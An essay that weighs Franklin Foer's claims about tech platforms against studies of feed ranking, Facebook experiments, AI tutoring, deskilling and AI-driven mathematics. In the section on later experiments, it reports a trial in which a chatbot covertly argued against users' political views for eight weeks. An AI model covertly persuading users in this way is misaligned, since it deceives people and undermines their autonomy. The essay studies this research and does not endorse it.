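Few people look far beyond such suggestions, however. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, reported that recommendations led to about 80 per cent of the hours people watched on Netflix. Each viewer sees a short list, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that personal recommendations spread the audience's viewing over roughly four times as many titles as a list of the most popular ones would.

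In Foer's own Netflix example, algorithms suggest which genres of film to commission. This could narrow choice more seriously, because viewers can't search for a film that nobody made.

In Foer's loan example, the program replaces the loan officer's choice rather than the applicant's. He told Salon that a lender once had to read an applicant's file and perhaps meet the applicant, whereas a program now returns the answer. The applicant can no longer try to persuade the officer. That can be a real loss, but officers could also be prejudiced. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid more than equally risky white borrowers. The gap at online lenders was about the same as elsewhere for one major type of mortgage and smaller for another.

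American lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse credit, but Facebook doesn't have to tell a user why a sister's photo never appears.

### Whose judgment the machine carries out

Foer's central point is that outsourcing thinking to a machine means outsourcing it to the organization that runs the machine. When Brooke Gladstone of On the Media asked him what was new about that, he replied that people had largely accepted Facebook's view of itself. He said they knew vaguely that their data might be used to influence them, but had not seen how others could use it against them.

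The ranking formulas bear him out, since the company sets the value of a comment or a share.

Foer's best example is video. He told KQED's *'The Existential Threat of Big Tech'* that Facebook was filling people's feeds with video because it made money, and that media companies had invested in video to keep their audiences there. A few months later, in January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook had begun to show fewer viral videos, which had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. The episode supports Foer's view that Facebook holds the power, but it complicates his claim that the feed's hidden purpose is to take as much attention as possible. Zuckerberg did argue, however, that the change would be good for the business in the long run.

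Foer accepts that newspaper editors also decided what people read, but he told Salon that readers knew somebody was making those decisions. Newspaper readers could also discuss the same stories, since they all had the same front page. Two Facebook users who disagree about the news may not know how different their feeds are.

### Foer's evidence from Facebook

Facebook tested whether emotions are contagious by withholding whole posts from people's feeds. Foer wrongly says that it removed the positive words from some people's feeds and the negative words from others'. The paper, by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues from Cornell, appears with a note by the journal's editor, Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The experiment covered 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. For one group, each post with at least one positive word had a 10 to 90 per cent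 chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed at each viewing. For another group, the same applied to posts with a negative word. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random, and all the missing posts stayed on the friends' own pages.

People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand than the control group, a difference of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the control group would have used a larger share of positive words than a randomly chosen person from this group about 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the experiment had had no effect. The researchers counted words and did not measure feelings, so people may have just matched the tone around them.

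Kramer and his colleagues answered the objection that the effects were small by saying that they add up across a huge network, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The total is large, but the effect gives Facebook very little power over any one person's mood. Foer's ethical complaint doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Verma wrote that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

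The voting experiment tested a banner and did not involve ranking. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook put the banner above the feeds of about 60 million American adults. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 people got the banner without the pictures, and 613,000 got no banner. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no banner. Given the margin of error, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.72 points. The banner without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

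Bond and colleagues estimated that the banner produced 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through close friends, together 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. Foer omits this estimate and quotes only their remark that "more of the 0.60% growth in turnout" since 2006 might have come from the message. That remark referred to Facebook users they had been unable to match to voting records. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

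Even the smaller figure gives Foer reason to worry, since George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In 2014 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in The New Republic, which Foer then edited, that a company could show such a banner only to people likely to support its favoured candidate. Nobody has shown that Facebook did so.

Foer also says that Facebook can predict users' race, sexual orientation, relationship status and drug use from their "likes" alone. The research, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel of Cambridge and Microsoft, used the likes of 58,466 American volunteers (*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, 2013). They reported 95 per cent accuracy in telling Black from white users and 88 per cent in telling gay from straight men, but only 65 to 73 per cent in predicting relationship status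 and the use of drugs, alcohol or cigarettes.

The 88 per cent means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model would correctly pick which was gay 88 per cent of the time. It would do much worse at finding gay men in a crowd. Only 4.3 per cent of the men in the sample were gay, or 43 in 1,000. A model this accurate might detect 80 per cent of them, about 34 men, but wrongly flag 20 per cent of the other 957, about 191 men, so only 15 per cent of the men it flagged would be gay.

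The method can still expose people, because fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. But it doesn't support Foer's statement that Facebook believes it understands users better than they understand themselves, because for most traits the researchers checked the model's predictions against the volunteers' own profiles and answers.

Foer's figure that 60 per cent of users didn't know about the algorithm appears to come from Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*. They interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, and 25 of them, or 62.5 per cent, were unaware that Facebook filtered their feeds. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, the share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 76 per cent. Foer calls the study "the best research" without mentioning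 its size.

Some of the people interviewed had thought that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two weren't close, when Facebook had probably filtered the posts out. Eslami and colleagues found that knowing about the algorithm made a difference, although Foer writes that it "wouldn't really matter". Of the 30 people who answered a follow-up message months later, 83 per cent said they had changed how they used Facebook. Many had switched to the most recent posts or become more careful about what they liked. More than half of the original 40 had come to appreciate the filtering by the end of the first session.

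### Later experiments

Researchers have since run longer tests of ranking itself. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

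Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around that election, which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. The comparison was therefore with a feed that contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

Experiments on X have found political effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale if they saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about as much if they saw more.

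In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who moved the other way did not shift back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

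This may help explain the 2020 result. Guess and colleagues switched ranking off for people who had lived with it for years, and by then it could already have influenced whom they followed and what they believed. Their experiment measured the effect of switching ranking off, not the effects it had already had.

Foer told KQED that the invisibility of algorithms increases their power. A trial with chatbots suggests that hidden influence can be much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. A feed works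 differently from a chatbot and may influence people for years, but Foer cannot assume that people are most easily led when they don't notice.

### Free will

No experiment is needed to show that algorithms narrow options, because someone with 1,500 posts waiting won't read them all, and any order will leave some unseen. The experiments show that companies can also change people's behaviour. The effect is usually small for opinions and votes and larger for the time people spend.

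Neither finding shows that anyone has lost their free will. An increase of 0.39 percentage points in turnout means that, on balance, about one person in 250 voted who otherwise wouldn't have, and that person still decided to vote. A phone call from a friend might have had the same result, and nobody would say the call took away the voter's free will.

Foer has a better argument if free will means something more than being able to do otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have free will when the desires they act on are the ones they want to act on. An addict who hates the craving but gives in to it lacks this freedom. Some social media use fits this description. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users to estimate that self-control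 problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That estimate covers everything that draws people to the apps, including their friends, so ranking accounts for only part of it.

Foer moved towards this view when Gladstone asked him what was at stake. He said that societies restrict subliminal advertising and demand transparency to protect people's capacity to make good decisions. A person can have more or less of that capacity, so it can be eroded, and lawmakers can protect it without settling what free will is. Since 2023 the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Evidence from X suggests that people who switch to such a feed may keep much of what the ranked feed gave them, because they still follow the accounts it led them to.

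## Whether handing over thinking weakens it

Foer thinks that people who leave their decisions to machines will get worse at thinking. He told On the Media that technology companies were racing to build assistants that would guide a person through the day. He could see the attraction, since everyone would like more free time, but he worried that people would one day find that giving up control had made them "stupider".

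The fear that handing over thinking weakens it is about ability. Foer also fears that people will lose the privacy and quiet they need to think, and even the reason to do it. These fears need separate evidence, because someone may be able to write an essay but never have an undisturbed hour for it, or see no point when a program will do it in seconds.

### Surveillance and interruption

Foer told Keen that people who know someone is watching start to shape their thoughts to suit the watcher, and become "cautious and conformist". One of Foer's heroes is Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Brandeis believed that people could debate in public only after forming their opinions in private.

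The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found something like this in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects then fell by roughly a fifth, though nobody had forbidden anyone to read them. But those readers had reason to fear the government, which can arrest people, while advertisers can't.

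Surveillance also makes people cautious only if they notice it, whereas Foer thinks algorithms are more powerful when people don't notice them. Both effects can occur in the same person only if that person knows about the tracking but not what Facebook does with the data.

Foer also objects to interruptions. In The Verge's *Franklin Foer on how Silicon Valley is threatening our humanity*, he agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that his book could be summed up by the claim that technology companies are "destroying the possibility of contemplation". He said people who drift from click to click don't slow down enough to be on guard against propaganda. Notifications from Twitter and Apple News kept arriving while he was writing one of his answers to Keen.

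Stephen Schmalhofer, who reviewed the book for the Kirk Center, thinks Foer is entirely right about the interruptions but vague about what contemplation is for. Foer writes of people striving to become "masters of our mastery", but Schmalhofer, writing as a Christian, thinks they should contemplate something greater than themselves. Foer gave a more practical reason for contemplation when he told On the Media that people without time to think make bad decisions, especially democratic ones, and are less present in their conversations.

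### An old alarm

Keen put to Foer the obvious objection that writing, printed books, the novel, cinema and television had each set off apocalyptic forecasts, and culture had survived them all. The best-known early forecast of this kind is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who fears that writing will make people forgetful.

The king was probably right about memory. Few readers today could recite an epic poem, as some people in societies without writing could. So a warning may be right about the loss of a mental skill, and people may still think the exchange a good one. This is a problem for Foer, because he has to show that handing over thinking to machines is a bad exchange.

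Foer replied that the new machines filter reality for the profit of the companies that run them, but newspapers and television networks did that too. A better answer, which wasn't available when he wrote, is that machines can now write a student's essay, whereas television could only distract the student from it.

Foer gave a modest example of a lost skill in Finger Lakes Public Radio's *'World Without Mind'*, an NPR interview. He said that he grew up using maps and remembering telephone numbers, and that his phone now does both. Dahmani and Bohbot tested the part about maps in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). Among 50 regular drivers, those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of them three years later, and the heavier users had declined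 more. Thirteen people is a very small sample, but the result is what Foer would expect. A navigation app run by a charity would presumably have the same effect, so the weakening of skills and the power of companies are separate problems, though Foer usually presents them together.

Some reviewers found the book nostalgic. In the Los Angeles Times, Steven Zeitchik called its case "cogently scary" but thought it occasionally slipped into "alarmism and get-off-my-lawn-ism" and was too preoccupied with journalism and creativity. The Millions' *Will the Internet Destroy Us All?* (2018) points out that Foer writes from "relative privilege", having risen in his profession before journalists relied on Twitter to promote their work. That may explain what he mourns, but finding out whether people's thinking gets weaker requires measurement.

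### Learning and working with AI

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using an outside aid to do mental work. People almost always do better work while they have the aid, so the useful test is what they can do without it afterwards.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran such a test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor, built on the same model, that followed teachers' instructions to give hints and hold back answers. A third group had only their books and notes. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ChatGPT-like program than with books alone, and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. When everyone then took an exam without help, students who had used the ChatGPT-like program scored 17 per cent lower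 than the book group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the book group.

The tutor's design removed the harm, then, but its huge advantage in practice left no measurable trace in the exam.

Adults learning a trade show a similar effect. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, about half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant hadn't even saved a significant amount of time. Programmers who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. (The research came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.)

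This helps explain why some trials of AI tutors seem to conflict. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of using Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That is more than a year of typical progress, and enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

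Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, whereas the American figure measures the effect of giving students access to a tutor, which they could use well, badly or not at all. I suspect this difference matters most, but the trials also differed in the students' ages, the teaching they would otherwise have had, and whether results came from a test or course grades. Two results aren't enough to tell which difference was responsible. In a third trial, *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy teaching site. Students seldom opened its AI tutor, and their gains were small, similar to those without the tutor.

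Foer's word "stupider" implies that people lose abilities they already had, and the best evidence for that comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the system, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it arrived and 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. But the doctors were experienced, so they can't simply have failed to learn the skill.

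The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. These are people's own accounts of their effort, and checking a reliable tool less often can be sensible. Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) found a strong negative correlation (−0.68) between AI use and critical thinking among 666 people in Britain, but people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

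None of these studies followed people for years, which is the timescale Foer has in mind.

### Sameness and the reason to create

In an excerpt from the book published by Gizmodo, Foer notes that news agencies already used algorithms to report on baseball games and earthquakes. He argues that if algorithms can replicate the creative process, "there's little reason to nurture human creativity". He asks why anyone should go through the torture of writing when a computer can instantly produce something seemingly as good.

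For some readers and some kinds of writing, computers' work became "seemingly as good" as people's years ago. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets. The participants, most of whom did not read poetry regularly, were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

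But Foer's conclusion follows only if people create things solely for the sake of the product. The board game Go is a useful case, because machines have played it better than any human since about 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The professionals played better and tried more new moves after machines overtook them. But Lee Sedol, the champion whom Google's AlphaGo beat in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

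Go professionals can still earn a living because audiences want to watch people compete, but copywriters have no such audience. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that after ChatGPT appeared, Upwork freelancers in the occupations most exposed to it got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. These falls are small and early. If they grow, the danger to creativity may be that beginners lose the routine work that used to pay them while they learned, even if they still very much want to write.

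There is also some evidence that AI makes writing more alike. Chayka (2025), in *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts*, describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which more than fifty students wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google Search or unaided. When asked whether the fortunate have a greater moral duty to help others, everyone in the ChatGPT group argued for the duty, while essays from the other groups included criticism of philanthropy. In one round, 80 per cent of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote from the essay they had just handed in. Electrodes also recorded less brain activity in this group. That finding got more press attention than it deserved, because people who do less of a task would be expected to show less brain activity during it, and this doesn't mean their brains have weakened.

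Researchers at Cornell asked Indians and Americans about their favourite food and holiday. The answers of those who wrote with AI suggestions became more similar to one another and more Western, and their most common choices were pizza and Christmas. In a third experiment, at Santa Clara University, people who used ChatGPT to think of improvements to a stuffed toy, among other tasks, came up with more similar ideas than people who used a deck of cards with cryptic prompts. Max Kreminski, who worked on the analysis, told Chayka that users start with their own ideas but slip into a "curationist mode", choosing among the machine's ideas. All three experiments were small.

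In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from AI. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and better written, but the stories were also more like one another. This looks like the conformity that Foer feared, but he expected it to come from surveillance and from feeds that promote what is already popular. Here it comes from a tool that people choose to use, and they may have good reason to keep using it, since their own stories improve.

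### The "end of theory"

Foer thinks scientific inquiry could lose its human part as well. His example is an essay by Anderson (2008), then the editor of the technology magazine Wired. *The End of Theory* argues that scientists with enough data can stop making and testing hypotheses, because computers will find the patterns by themselves. "Correlation is enough," Anderson wrote. Foer concedes that algorithms find patterns nobody would think to look for. Walmart, for instance, learned from its sales records that customers stock up on strawberry Pop-Tarts before a big storm. But he thinks that engineers who have "tortured" data to get an answer will tend to get the one they wanted.

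Scientists objected to the essay straight away. In Discover, the physicist Sean Carroll replied that understanding is in some sense the main goal of science, so a list of unexplained patterns would miss that goal. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira called the argument "deeply confused" in *The End of Theory* (Earning My Turns, 2008), arguing that without constraints in the statistical models, the patterns would be mere coincidences.

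Suppose a program compares each of 1,000 unrelated measurements with every other, making 499,500 pairs. If only one pair in a thousand looks related by chance, the program will report about 500 false discoveries.

Google ran into this problem a few months after Anderson's essay, when it launched a service that estimated the spread of flu from searches. Its engineers had compared about 50 million search terms with past flu figures, and had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which is also popular in winter. Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the service later predicted more than double the actual proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

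AI's 2026 results in mathematics are a much harder test for both Anderson and Foer. The most famous is November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. A smooth formula estimates how many there are up to any given point, and the hypothesis tightly limits the formula's error. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

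If correlation were enough, mathematicians could have accepted the hypothesis long ago. It is equivalent to a statement about where a certain function equals zero, and computers had checked more than twelve trillion of these points without finding an exception. Mathematicians had good reason to hold out for a proof, because only a proof can rule out exceptions beyond the cases checked. The same smooth formula gives slightly too high a count of the primes at every large number anyone has tested, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low a count infinitely often.

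So AI has contributed to mathematics by producing theory, the opposite of what Anderson predicted. The Riemann hypothesis is not the only case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a machine might find simply by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

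This changes who finds things out. A new proof doesn't make any mathematician less able, though it might discourage some of them. *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), by the American mathematician William Thurston, describes a human precedent. In the 1970s he solved problems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other people left the field. He heard that mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because he was solving all its problems. Thurston didn't think the subject was exhausted. He blamed the way he had written up his results, which gave others the theorems but little of the understanding behind them. In his next field he put far more effort into explaining how he thought, and many people joined him. If he was right, whether the AI proofs discourage mathematicians will depend partly on how much people can learn from them.

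### Food, paper and disconnection

Foer takes hope from the history of food. He told Finger Lakes Public Radio that Americans once thought TV dinners were brilliant because they did away with pots and pans, then found out fifty years later that the makers had "basically engineered" them to make people fat. He thinks companies are doing the same to what people read. When he spoke with Keen, he proposed an organic movement for the mind, in which people would give up some efficiency for quality, as they do at a farmers' market. Amazon had bought the organic grocer Whole Foods weeks before Foer's book came out, and Keen asked whether the company might end up buying the movement he proposed.

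The Dublin Review of Books admits that the idea may seem naive but defends it by pointing out that food companies have cut sugar, salt and fat. It adds that they never do so voluntarily, which suggests that shoppers' good taste won't be enough without pressure on the companies.

Foer told The Verge that people should think better of themselves for consuming the "right" intellectual goods, and called this "a very elitist sort of attitude". He defended it by saying that culture needs standards and that the answer to bad elites is better ones. The comparison with food is weaker here because nobody can measure the effects of living on clickbait the way doctors can weigh people who live on TV dinners. It works better for skills, since a family that eats TV dinners every night may forget how to cook, and an exam without AI can measure that kind of loss.

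Foer recommends "a moderate, workable version of Luddism", with regular spells of deliberate disconnection spent reading on paper. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that he was heartened by signs that readers were returning to printed books. In *Don't throw away your printed books* (2018), Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies with about 170,000 participants and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on screens. The advantage appeared with informational texts but not with stories, so it may not extend to the novels that, according to The Millions, Foer wants everyone to start reading again.

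Disconnecting helped people in at least one large experiment. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Their ability to sustain attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. But only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The Millions had doubted that willpower could overcome such well-funded distraction, given that people's families, friends and jobs are online.

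The Polish doctors would probably need to keep examining some patients without the AI. A weekend offline would do little for them, because their problem isn't distraction. Similarly, the US aviation regulator has since 2013 encouraged airlines to have pilots regularly fly by hand.
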